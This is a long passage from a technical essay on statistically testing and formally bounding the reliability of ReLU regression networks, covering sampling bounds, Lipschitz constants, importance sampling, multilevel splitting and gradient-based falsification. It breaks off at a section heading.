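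The six hours are for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per run, but reliability requirements are often set per hour of flight. A network that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run. (Zakrzewski gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, which is ten times too high.) By the rule of three, showing that the network meets this target takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ draws without a failure, or nearly three and a half years at a microsecond each. A thousand processors could do this in a little over a day, so the test is still possible, but only if the network and the check are both very fast.

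A less strict target may be enough if the rest of the aircraft system filters out isolated errors. Suppose that harm occurs only after three bad outputs in a row. If successive inputs were independent, a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 per run would meet the hourly target. But an aircraft's state changes little in a tenth of a second, and Zakrzewski warns that an input in the failure region is likely to be followed by another.

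### Systems that run in real time

The same arithmetic rules out testing slower systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The average time to the first failure would be about 1.1 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

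Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, while one with one input a month needs 16 days. They expect few real-time systems to qualify, since slower systems usually take longer to compute each answer. A small regression network that stands in for a simulation could qualify, because it can run in microseconds and engineers may use it only occasionally.

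*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. As Sidrane and colleagues report it, showing a rate of one failure per 10⁹ hours takes at least 10⁹ hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years. That is only a minimum, because a car that averages one failure per billion hours would get through a billion hours without a failure 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure.

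Koopman and Wagner propose avoiding the problem by having a simpler safety function monitor the complex driving function. Engineers could then apply existing software safety methods.

The table gives the time needed to run 3 billion tests one after another. That many tests without a failure limit the failure probability to 10⁻⁹ per test. The one-second simulation time is an example.

| One test | Time per test | Time for 3 billion tests |
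|---|---|---|
| Small network with a very fast check | 1 microsecond | 50 minutes |
| 152-layer network | 0.0709 seconds | 6.7 years |
| Network plus a simulation of the correct answer | 1 second | 95 years |
| One driving manoeuvre | 1 minute | 5,700 years |
| One hour of driving or flight | 1 hour | 342,000 years |

Many regression networks with an error requirement belong in the third row, because the simulation takes far longer to run than the network. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso warn that measuring unlikely violations may take a prohibitive number of samples, and suggest analysing the network's structure to reduce that number.

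### Draws that are not independent

The formula (1 − p)ᴺ is correct only if the draws are independent, and recorded flight data usually aren't. A million readings at ten a second come from about 28 hours of flight. If conditions vary between one-hour flights but hardly within them, the readings are equivalent to about 28 independent tests, and the upper limit on the share of failing flights is about 10% instead of 3 in a million.

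The more evenly spread samples of the previous section are not independent either. With two points and two inputs, a Latin hypercube sample puts one point in each of two diagonally opposite quarters of the input square. Suppose the network fails everywhere in one diagonal pair of quarters and nowhere else, so p is one half. The sample misses the failures half the time, while two independent draws would both miss them only a quarter of the time. The zero-failure bound therefore does not hold for Latin hypercube samples. It does not hold for a fixed Sobol sequence either, because the sequence involves no random draws.

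Even ordinary computer-generated draws come from a fixed formula whose output only looks random. Zakrzewski notes that the formula must produce a long enough sequence before it repeats. A formula that repeats after 2³² numbers would start reusing them after about 20 million draws of 216 inputs each.

### A slightly wrong distribution

The bound limits the failure probability under the distribution the tester used. Inputs in service may follow a different distribution, and a small difference between the two can raise the failure probability above the bound.

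Suppose a network with one input fails whenever that input is above 4.8. If the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the tester assumes, the failure probability is 0.8 in a million, and a million draws will contain no failures about 45% of the time. When that happens, the tester reports an upper limit of 3 in a million. But if the standard deviation in service is 1.1, the true failure probability is 6.4 in a million, more than twice that limit.

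The same 10% mistake in the standard deviation matters more when the claimed limit on the failure probability is lower. If the network fails above 6.2, a run of 3 billion draws has about a 43% chance of containing no failures, which would give a limit of 10⁻⁹. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the failure probability in service is almost nine times that limit. More draws cannot correct this, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

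Sampling gives no evidence about conditions that the test distribution leaves out. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 has a frozen sensor and that the test distribution never produces such readings. The network could fail on all of those flights, so the tester cannot claim a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000, however many samples pass. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ by sampling, the tester would have to know the operating distribution to within about one part in a billion.

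Mangal and colleagues note that the input distribution is typically unknown and that testers approximate it from data. Sidrane and colleagues object that Zakrzewski's method assumes a distribution, and that a slight error in it undermines the safety claim. Zakrzewski replies that every statistical reliability calculation for aircraft certification needs assumptions of this kind. This is a fair defence of using statistics, but it doesn't make a particular distribution accurate to nine decimal places.

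If the network is part of a control system, its outputs influence its later inputs, so the operating distribution depends on the network itself. Zakrzewski suggests simulating the whole system to obtain this distribution.

### Checking each answer

A person or a tool has to check whether each output is correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than running the program. The check can also be wrong. If it misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

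Mistakes that always affect the same inputs are more serious. If engineers train a network on a simulation and then use the same simulation as the reference for the test, the network can copy the simulation's errors about the physics and still pass every time. Zakrzewski argues that an additional uncertainty of 10⁻⁹ from sampling matters little beside the uncertainty in the reference model. This argument supports random testing as a check that the network matches the model, but the model's errors remain in the final system.

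### Reusing a test sample

The calculation also requires the tester to settle on the network before looking at the sample. Suppose engineers train 100 networks, each with a failure probability of 4 in a million, and test each one on a million fresh draws. About two will pass by luck. If the engineers keep one of these and report a limit of 3 in a million, their claim is false. To allow for 100 candidates, they can divide the 5% risk by 100, which raises the limit to 7.6 in a million.

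Retraining on the failures and repeating the test on the same draws gives weaker evidence, because the test points have become training data. In the extreme case, a network could fit them all exactly and be wrong everywhere else.

Relaxing the limit on the output doesn't require a new sample, unlike changing the network. If the original limit was 0.5 and the largest error in the sample is 0.7, the tester can report 0.7 as the new limit, with the usual 3/N bound on how often the error exceeds it. Wilks's argument covers this because the largest value in a sample is a valid tolerance limit.

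Engineers who repair a faulty system may hope to use earlier tests as evidence by extrapolating the trend of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, reaching a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours would take 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Such a trend is even less trustworthy for a neural network. Retraining can change every weight and introduce failures at inputs that used to pass, so the tester has to restart the count of failure-free draws after any change to the network.

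## How a network can fail between passing points

A sample without failures puts an upper bound on how often a network is likely to fail, but the output can still change a great deal between two inputs that pass. This can happen because a ReLU network builds its output from linear pieces.

### Linear regions

For a given network input, each ReLU unit is on if the input to its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output follows a single linear formula. The inputs that share the same on-off pattern form a linear region.

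A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁹ for the 330 units of the Airbus network. Many of these patterns may match no input. But the first layer computes 165 weighted sums of 216 loads, and if none of those sums is a combination of the others, each of that layer's 2¹⁶⁵ patterns (about 5 × 10⁴⁹) occurs for some set of loads, though perhaps not within the permitted ranges. A million tests can produce at most a million different patterns.

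A passing test gives the output at one point in one region. Even a tester who worked out the formula for that region could use it only up to the border, where a unit switches on or off and the slope can change abruptly. Monte Carlo testing doesn't use the fact that the formulas in different regions come from the same weights.

Knowing a network's size isn't enough to determine its outputs between sampled points. Berner and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to learn a ReLU network to a guaranteed accuracy at every input grows exponentially with the number of input variables and the number of layers. This holds for any training algorithm, even if its designer knows the architecture. The theorem is about training, but a tester who sees only sampled outputs has the same problem.

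The example network with ten inputs has 2,048 linear regions. For each input, one of two units is on, depending on which side of cᵢ it lies, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The last unit doubles this number because it is on inside the bump and off outside it. A million uniform draws put about a hundred points or more in each of the 1,024 regions outside the bump, where the error is zero. They usually put none in the other 1,024, which contain all of the network's errors.

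### A small failure region with a gentle slope

The bump rises gradually. Moving one input by 1% of its range changes the error by at most 0.025. The failure region is small because ten inputs have to be near the centre at the same time.

The ten differences from c must add up to less than 0.2, so one of them can be close to 0.2 only if the other nine are close to zero. The region that meets this condition is smaller in volume than a cube of side 0.4 by a factor of 10!, or about 3.6 million. The table shows the same bump, with the same slope of 2.5 per input, in networks with fewer inputs.

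| Inputs | Share of the box with an error above 0 | Share with an error above 0.5 | Uniform draws for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 6 |
| 2 | 32% | 8% | 36 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 1.1% | 280 |
| 5 | 0.27% | 0.0085% | 35,000 |
| 10 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |

With ten inputs, the 10¹¹ draws in the last row would take about 29 hours at a microsecond each, so a tester with a fast network could find this failure. But the first million results would give the tester no reason to continue. If the slope were 5 per input instead of 2.5, the failure region would shrink by a factor of 1,024, and the same search would take more than three years.

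The example shows only that a ReLU network can fail in this way, not how often trained networks do.

### Closing the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

A tester can rule out hidden bumps with a Lipschitz constant for the error. The tightest one for a function f, written L, is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

holds for every pair of inputs in the domain. By Niederreiter's result, no untested error can exceed the largest tested error plus L × r, where r is the coverage radius.

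L depends on the measure of distance. With the largest-coordinate distance, a move of length t can change all ten inputs by t. The error in the example can then change by up to 10 × 2.5 × t, so L is 25.

Suppose every tested error is zero. To prove that no error exceeds 0.5, the tester needs 25 × r to be at most 0.5, so r can be at most 0.02. A regular grid achieves this with 25 values per input, or 25¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴ points. Testing them at a microsecond each takes about three years.

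On the example network, this grid would correctly fail to prove that the error stays within the limit. One of its points lies within 0.02 of c in every coordinate, and the error there is at least 0.5, so the bound on the untested errors is at least 1. Random search finds the same bump with about a thousandth as many points, but the grid would detect every function with this Lipschitz constant that breaks the limit.

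The grid must be finer if the network has even small errors at the tested points. If the largest tested error is 0.3, only 0.2 remains for the change between points. The grid then needs 63 values per input, or about 10¹⁸ points in total, ten thousand times as many. Adding inputs also increases the number of points. Twenty inputs with the same slope of 2.5 each give L = 50, and the original proof would need 50²⁰ ≈ 10³⁴ points.

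Zakrzewski tried this approach on aircraft fuel gauges. As Sidrane and colleagues describe it, he used a network with one layer of smooth units and replaced the physical model with a lookup table, so that he could easily calculate a Lipschitz constant for each. He needed both constants because the error is the difference between the network's output and the correct answer, and either can change between grid points. Sidrane and colleagues object that the method works only for such simple networks and that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

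### Slopes observed in a sample

The guarantee holds only if the value used for L is at least as large as the true one. The largest slope measured in the sample, either between pairs of tested points or from the gradient at each point, is only a lower limit on L, because there may be a steeper slope somewhere else. In 97 of 100 runs on the example network, every slope in the sample would be zero, so the tester would set L to 0 and wrongly conclude that the error is zero everywhere.

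Statistical methods have the same limitation. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that data cannot give an upper bound on L unless every point has been sampled, because L is the largest slope over the whole space. A sample does support a lower confidence bound. Adjusting the confidence level makes this bound overestimate L more often, but does not guarantee that it will. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) adds that estimating L from random samples becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, whatever the function.

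In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) measured how much sampling can underestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. One of the networks, trained on wine-quality data, has 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 units. These units sort pairs of values instead of applying a ReLU, but the network is still piecewise linear. The largest gradient at five million grid points had a Euclidean norm of 1.629, while the exact Lipschitz constant over all inputs is 4.23. Even when every input is restricted to between −0.1 and 0.1, the exact constant is 3.32. With 11 inputs, a grid of five million points has only about four values for each input.

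On a smaller ReLU network for the same data, the same procedure gave a slope of 1.677, close to the exact value of 1.74. For the larger network, the sampled slope was less than half the true value. A tester with only the samples could not have told which estimate was accurate.

### CLEVER

In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER for estimating how large a change to an input must be to fool a classifier. The steeper the network is near an input, the smaller the change needed. CLEVER measures the gradient at random points around the input to estimate the largest slope there.

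Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample. He took a network that is sensitive to small changes and added a step before it that rounds each input up to the nearest of 255 levels. The combined function is a staircase with zero gradient at almost every point. CLEVER therefore gives the network a very high robustness estimate, as it would for a constant function, although a small change can still move an input to another level.

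CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a fifth of each step, a random value of one input lands on a flat part four times out of five. By narrowing the ramps, he can bring the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as close to zero as he likes.

He also points out that rounding can accidentally flatten a gradient. For example, a unit with an S-shaped response can be so far from its middle range that the computed slope is exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so the user can't tell a robust network from a failed measurement.

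*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's raw outputs, before any final S-shaped function, and that with a large number of random points, some are likely to fall outside areas where the gradient is misleading. It treats networks that round their inputs as a separate case. This is a reasonable answer to accidental flattening in the last layer, but it still depends on sampling, and for any fixed number of samples, ramps can be narrow enough for the samples to miss them.

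A random sample can miss both Goodfellow's steep, thin ramps and the bump in the example network, which is gentle and wide along each axis. To rule them out, a tester has to get L from the weights.

### Multiplying the layer norms

The simplest bound computed from the weights treats each layer separately. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the steps for computing it.

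1. Each weight matrix has an operator norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector.
2. Multiplying two inputs by the matrix therefore increases the distance between them by at most this factor. The constants that the layer adds cancel out in the difference.
3. Applying a ReLU to each result never increases the distance.
4. The distance between two outputs of the whole network is therefore at most the product of all the norms times the distance between the inputs.

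This bound is sound, meaning it is never below the true L, and it takes almost no time to compute. But it is usually too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the difference between two inputs by the maximum possible amount. In practice, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs that are off remove part of the difference.

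In the example network, the first layer has a norm of 1 for the largest-coordinate distance, and the second adds up 20 terms with a weight of 2.5 each, so its norm is 50. The product of the two norms is 50, twice the true L of 25. The product is too high because it allows for both units of each pair, ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ) and ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ), to be on at once, which is impossible. A tester who relied on the bound of 50 would need a grid of 50¹⁰ points, about a thousand times as many as with the true value.

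The factor tends to grow with the number of layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to reproduce a wavy function of two inputs, using 15,000 sample points. With only two inputs, a dense grid search gives a good approximation of L. For a network with four layers, the search gave 6.56 and the product of norms was 33. With ten layers, the search gave 17.1 and the product was 19,248, more than a thousand times as high. Using that product to set the grid spacing would multiply the number of points by more than a million, even with two inputs.

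The SeqLip method takes two neighbouring layers at a time and finds the on-off pattern between them that allows the most stretching. It reduced the bound for the ten-layer network to 2,463, still about 140 times the value from the grid search.

The same networks were steeper between their training points than at them. In the ten-layer network, the largest gradient at any training point was 10.04, but the grid search found one of 17.1. This shows that 15,000 points can miss the steepest part of a trained network even with only two inputs, although a steeper slope is not in itself a failure.

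### Computing the constant exactly

For a piecewise linear network, L is the largest slope in any of its linear regions. The number of regions makes L hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

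Their proof used straight-line distance. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to other measures of distance, including the largest coordinate difference. It also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the exponent in the running time must grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Even approximating L to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

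These results are about the hardest cases, and some networks are easier. Splittgerber's program, ExLipBaB, calculates an upper limit on the slope over a group of linear regions. It discards the group if the limit is below a slope it has already found, and otherwise splits the group and tries again. If it stops early, it still returns valid upper and lower limits on L. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a similar scheme that uses exact slopes for the regions it has settled and upper limits for the rest.

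The table compares ExLipBaB's exact values with two upper bounds, the product of layer norms and LipSDP. When the input to a ReLU unit changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. LipSDP combines these conditions for all the units in one large optimisation problem to find the smallest L that can be proved from them. All the values use straight-line distance.

| Network in Splittgerber's tests | Product of norms | LipSDP | Exact L | Time for exact L |
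|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, 1 input, ReLU (average of 20) | 3.12 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 0.03 seconds |
| Abalone, 9 inputs, ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine, 11 inputs, 12 + 12 ReLU units | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 11 inputs, 24 + 24 sorting units | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Bike sharing, 13 inputs, ReLU | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 | 11 hours |

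On these small networks, the product of norms is at most about three and a half times too high, but for the smaller wine network this error would multiply the number of grid points by more than 600,000. LipSDP gives a much closer bound where it works.

The exact method quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. When Splittgerber doubled the width of the ReLU wine network to 24 units per layer, the program had not finished after 12 hours. On a bike-sharing network with sorting units, it had not finished after 24 hours. Both networks are far smaller than the Airbus network.

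LipSDP can return wrong bounds, which is more worrying than its delays. Its most precise version returned 1.30 for the smaller wine network and 5,895 for the bike-sharing network, both below the exact L. In theory the result is guaranteed to be an upper bound, but the numerical solver had not properly converged. (The 1.84 in the table comes from a less precise version.) A tester who trusted 5,895 would have spaced the grid too widely and could have reported a false proof.

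### Bounds for deeper networks

LipSDP's optimisation problem also grows with the number of layers, so it is slow and needs a lot of memory for deep networks. A newer method, ECLipsE, replaces the large problem with a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while a faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, usually gives looser ones.

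These methods produce one constant for all possible inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead bounds the slope within a chosen distance of one point. In a small region, many units can't switch, and the method uses this to tighten the bound from layer to layer. The resulting upper bound is proven to hold for every input in the region.

The method was tested on a network with five inputs, 30 layers of 128 units and random weights. The product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region was only 0.0015. The most precise version of the method gave a bound that fell sharply once the region's radius was down to 1/25, and approached the slope at the centre as the region shrank further. A random, untrained network may be unusually flat, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a trained network.

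Xu and Sivaranjani note that the local bound is close to the global one for large regions, where they recommend global methods that need less computation. A tester who needs a guarantee for the whole domain therefore has to cover it with small regions, and the number of regions again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, covering the domain with balls of radius 1/25 takes at least 1.8 million balls for five inputs and at least 37 trillion for ten.

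## Edge cases and the methods that search for them

When covering the whole input domain takes too many tests, a tester can focus on the inputs that seem most likely to cause a failure. Engineers often call these inputs edge cases, but they use the term for three different things, and a method that finds one kind can miss the others.

### Three kinds of edge case

An extreme combination has several inputs near the ends of their ranges at once, such as the heaviest permitted load on every part of a wing. In a rare operating condition, such as a flight with a frozen sensor, every reading may still be within its normal range. A small failure region can also lie among inputs that are neither extreme nor unusual, as the bump in the ten-input example network does, with its centre c near the middle of the box.

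Random samples rarely contain extreme values of many inputs at once. If ten independent inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, each has a 20% chance of being extreme, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. At least one input is extreme in 89% of draws (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a tester who looks at the inputs one by one will see good coverage of the extremes. But all ten are extreme in only 0.2¹⁰ of draws, about 1 in 10 million, and a run of a million draws has only a 10% chance of including such a combination. The chance that a single draw has one particular combination, such as all ten inputs above 0.9, is 1 in 10 billion.

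Testers can test the corners directly instead of relying on random draws to reach them. This is practical for ten or twenty inputs, but the number of corners doubles with each extra input, so the Airbus network has far too many to test. Testing the corners is guaranteed to find the largest error only for some kinds of function, such as linear ones, and it would find no error in the example network, where the error is zero at every corner.

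| Edge case | Example with ten inputs | Chance per uniform draw | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme combination | All ten inputs in an outer tenth | 1 in 10 million | Corner tests, or a gradient search if the error rises towards the corner |
| Rare operating condition | A frozen sensor | Depends on how the tester models it | Extra draws from that condition, reweighted afterwards |
| Small failure region | The region around c | 1 in 35 billion | A guided search if the error rises towards the region, otherwise a proof |

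Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, distinguish distributional error, which appears when the inputs in use differ from the training data, from adversarial error, which comes from small deliberate changes to an input. Collecting more realistic data helps with distributional error but may do nothing for adversarial error.

### Importance sampling

Suppose one flight in 10,000 has a frozen sensor, and the network fails on 2% of those flights and on no others. A million ordinary draws would include about 100 such flights and two failures. If the tester draws half of the million flights from the frozen-sensor condition, the sample will contain about 10,000 failures. This makes frozen sensors 5,000 times as common as they are in use, so the tester multiplies each failure by a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weighted failures give a failure probability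 of 2 in a million, which is the true value.

This method is importance sampling. If f is the density of the original distribution and q is the density of the one that the tester draws from (the proposal), the estimate from N draws is

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the draws xᵢ that fail.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain why this can save so many draws in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. With plain sampling, the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/p. A good proposal q makes failures common, so the number can grow much more slowly as p shrinks. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that f can.

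The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If a tester knew the centre c of the example network's bump, a proposal whose density fell by a factor of e for every 0.02 of summed distance from c would produce a failure in about 54% of draws. About 1,200 draws would then be enough to estimate the failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ to within about 5%, whereas plain sampling would need more than 10¹³. If the same proposal were centred 0.1 away from c in every coordinate, failures would be thousands of times rarer than under uniform sampling, and the estimate would almost certainly be zero.

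In theory, the best proposal is the original distribution restricted to the failure region, but constructing it requires knowing where the failures are, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The cross-entropy method approximates this proposal over several rounds.

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal.
2. Give each failing input its weight, f(x)/q(x).
3. Fit a new proposal to the weighted failures. For a normal distribution, the new centre is the weighted average of the failing inputs.
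4. Repeat until the proposal settles.

If no input in the first batch fails, there is nothing to average. Testers usually respond by lowering the error threshold for failure so that the tenth of the batch with the largest errors counts as failures, then raising it again in later rounds. This works if the errors increase towards the failure region. On the example network, every error in nearly every batch would be exactly zero, so the choice of the largest tenth would be arbitrary.

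A proposal distribution that finds one failure region can miss another. Suppose a single input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network fails above 4 and below −4. The failure probability is 6.3 in 100,000. If the tester moves the centre of the distribution to 4, about half of the draws fail, and a thousand draws give an estimate near 3.2 in 100,000 that hardly changes from run to run. This estimate is half the true value because the proposal produces a draw below −4 only about once in 10¹⁵ draws. When such a draw does occur, its weight is at least 26 billion, which makes the estimate far too high. Bai and colleagues describe this effect for failure sets with two separate parts.

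*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, a study of self-driving cars, warns that underestimated failure rates of this kind are very hard to detect. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, where a standard proposal distribution misses the third region and gives a biased estimate. A proposal with heavier tails, which draws more distant points, reduces this error.

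Another protection is a defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses one to evaluate language models. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the example with two tails, a million draws would include about three inputs below −4, enough on average to restore the missing half of the estimate. But this part of the sample is still plain Monte Carlo testing with a tenth of the draws, so it can't make up for a search that misses failures as rare as those of the ten-input network.

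For ReLU networks with normally distributed inputs, Bai and colleagues use exact optimisation to find the most probable failing input instead of guessing where failures are. They then exclude the half-space beyond that point and solve the problem again, repeating until no failures remain outside the excluded regions. The final proposal distribution is a mixture with one component centred on each point found. This method would find the bump, but only because it calculates with the network's weights, and the optimisation takes a lot of computation for large networks.

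### Multilevel splitting

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are may still know which passing inputs came closer to failing. Multilevel splitting uses this information to reach a rare failure through a series of more likely events. Physicists developed the idea around 1950 for particles passing through shields. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks.

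The method needs a score s(x) that reaches zero when the network fails. For an error limit of 0.5, the score could be s(x) = e(x) − 0.5. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw N inputs from the test distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. (For a non-uniform distribution, the rule also rejects some steps towards less likely inputs.)
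5. Set a new, higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero.

If P₁, P₂, …, P_K are the shares of inputs that reach each successive level, the estimated failure probability is their product,

p̂ = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K.

A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes a product of ten probabilities of one tenth, each of which a moderate sample can estimate well. The level would never reach zero for a network without failures, so Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm when the running product drops below a chosen threshold and report a failure probability of zero.

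One test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had shown that the network violated 172 of 500 requirements. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. This is strong evidence that splitting can find rare failures, although the network had few inputs and was a classifier rather than a regression network. On image networks with far more inputs, the copies needed more random steps to give accurate estimates.

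Splitting could also find the example network's failure region if the error rose steadily towards c from everywhere in the box. It would need about 10⁸ network runs with the settings that Webb and colleagues used, which were 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per level. Plain sampling needs about a thousand times as many runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

Splitting can't make progress on the actual network, because almost every input has a score of exactly −0.5. The top tenth of the scores are no higher than the rest, so the first level is −0.5, every input reaches it and the product stays at 1. As published, the algorithm would keep running without raising the level or reaching its stopping threshold. Even if a copy moved onto the bump, it could move off again. Webb and colleagues state that their estimate is unbiased only if the scores have a continuous distribution,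 which rules out such ties.

A newer version, from Tit, Furon and Rousset's *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), replaces the sharp levels with weights that favour inputs closer to failing, and uses the network's gradient to choose how the copies move. On a linear test problem with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², it was clearly more accurate than versions that moved the copies at random. Tit et al. also note that rare-event methods tend to underestimate small probabilities, since most runs give estimates that are slightly too low and a few give estimates that are far too high.

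*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. The method directs more samples to partial outputs that seem more likely to end in a failure, and it uses the model's internal activity to measure progress towards that failure. A regression network's hidden units could provide a similar signal where its output is flat, but only if their values change in a way that predicts failure.

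### Projected gradient search

The gradient of the error shows how to change each input to increase the error fastest. A computer can calculate it by working backwards through the network, which Tit and colleagues count as two ordinary runs. Projected gradient search moves the input in the direction of the gradient while keeping it inside the box.

1. Choose a random starting point x in the box.
2. Calculate the gradient of the error at x.
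3. Move each input by a small step α, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Return any input that has left its range to the nearest end of that range.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, check the requirement at each point and start again from a new random point.

In symbols, the update is x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇e(x))), where "clip" is the fourth step.

This search is good at finding some extreme combinations of inputs. If the error is linear and depends on every input, each step moves all the inputs towards the worst corner. With a step of 0.01, the search reaches that corner in at most 100 steps, whether the network has ten inputs or 216. With ten inputs, a random draw would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of landing near it.

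On the example network, the search reaches a failure within a few dozen steps of 0.001 from almost any start on the bump, because the gradient there points towards c in every coordinate. Outside the bump, the error and its gradient are both zero, so the search stays where it began. The bump has 1,024 times the volume of the failure region, so a random start is 1,024 times as likely to lead to a failure as a plain random draw. Even so, a million random starts would usually all miss the bump.

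A gradient can also lead a search away from the failure. If the network had a second, much wider bump with a peak of 0.4, most searches would climb it and stop at a passing input. Restarts help only if some of them begin close enough to the failure. Rounding inside a network can also flatten the gradient, as in Goodfellow's staircase.

A limit on the network's error is harder to test with gradients than a limit on its output, because the gradient of the error also depends on the correct answer. If that answer comes from a simulation that can't supply a gradient, the tester can follow only the gradient of the network's output, and the inputs with the highest outputs may not have the largest errors.

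A counterexample from this search shows that the network violates the requirement, but not how common failures are. Tit and colleagues point out that the counterexample could be an isolated point or part of a large failure region. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, therefore use a gradient search to decide where to concentrate importance sampling. They acknowledge that their estimate of the failure probability depends on the search being effective and that the method can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

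### Black-box falsification

A falsifier is a tool that searches for counterexamples, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist. A black-box falsifier treats the requirement as an optimisation problem and looks for the input with the highest score. It uses only the scores of the inputs it has tried, so it can search a network together with a simulation that has no gradient.

Simulated annealing searches for high-scoring inputs with one moving point. At each step it tries a random nearby input and moves there if the score is higher. If the score is lower by an amount Δ, it moves anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At T = 0.1, it accepts a drop of 0.1 about 37% of the time, which lets it leave a low peak. At T = 0.01, it accepts the same drop about once in 22,000 tries, so it settles on the peak it has reached.

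When each test involves a slow simulation, the tester can build a fast statistical model of the scores to choose the next input. A Gaussian process is common because it gives a predicted score m(x) and an uncertainty u(x) for every untested input. One rule selects the input with the highest m(x) + κ × u(x), where a larger κ favours unexplored areas. The tester runs that input, updates the model and repeats. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to locate likely failures, then importance sampling with a defensive mixture to put an upper bound on their probability.

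Both methods need scores that vary. On the example network, simulated annealing would move at random, accepting every move because no score is ever lower. The Gaussian process would predict the same score everywhere, so the rule would select the input with the greatest uncertainty, usually one far from all earlier tests. This would spread the tests evenly through the box, and a limited number of points would again have to cover ten dimensions.

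### Test-coverage criteria

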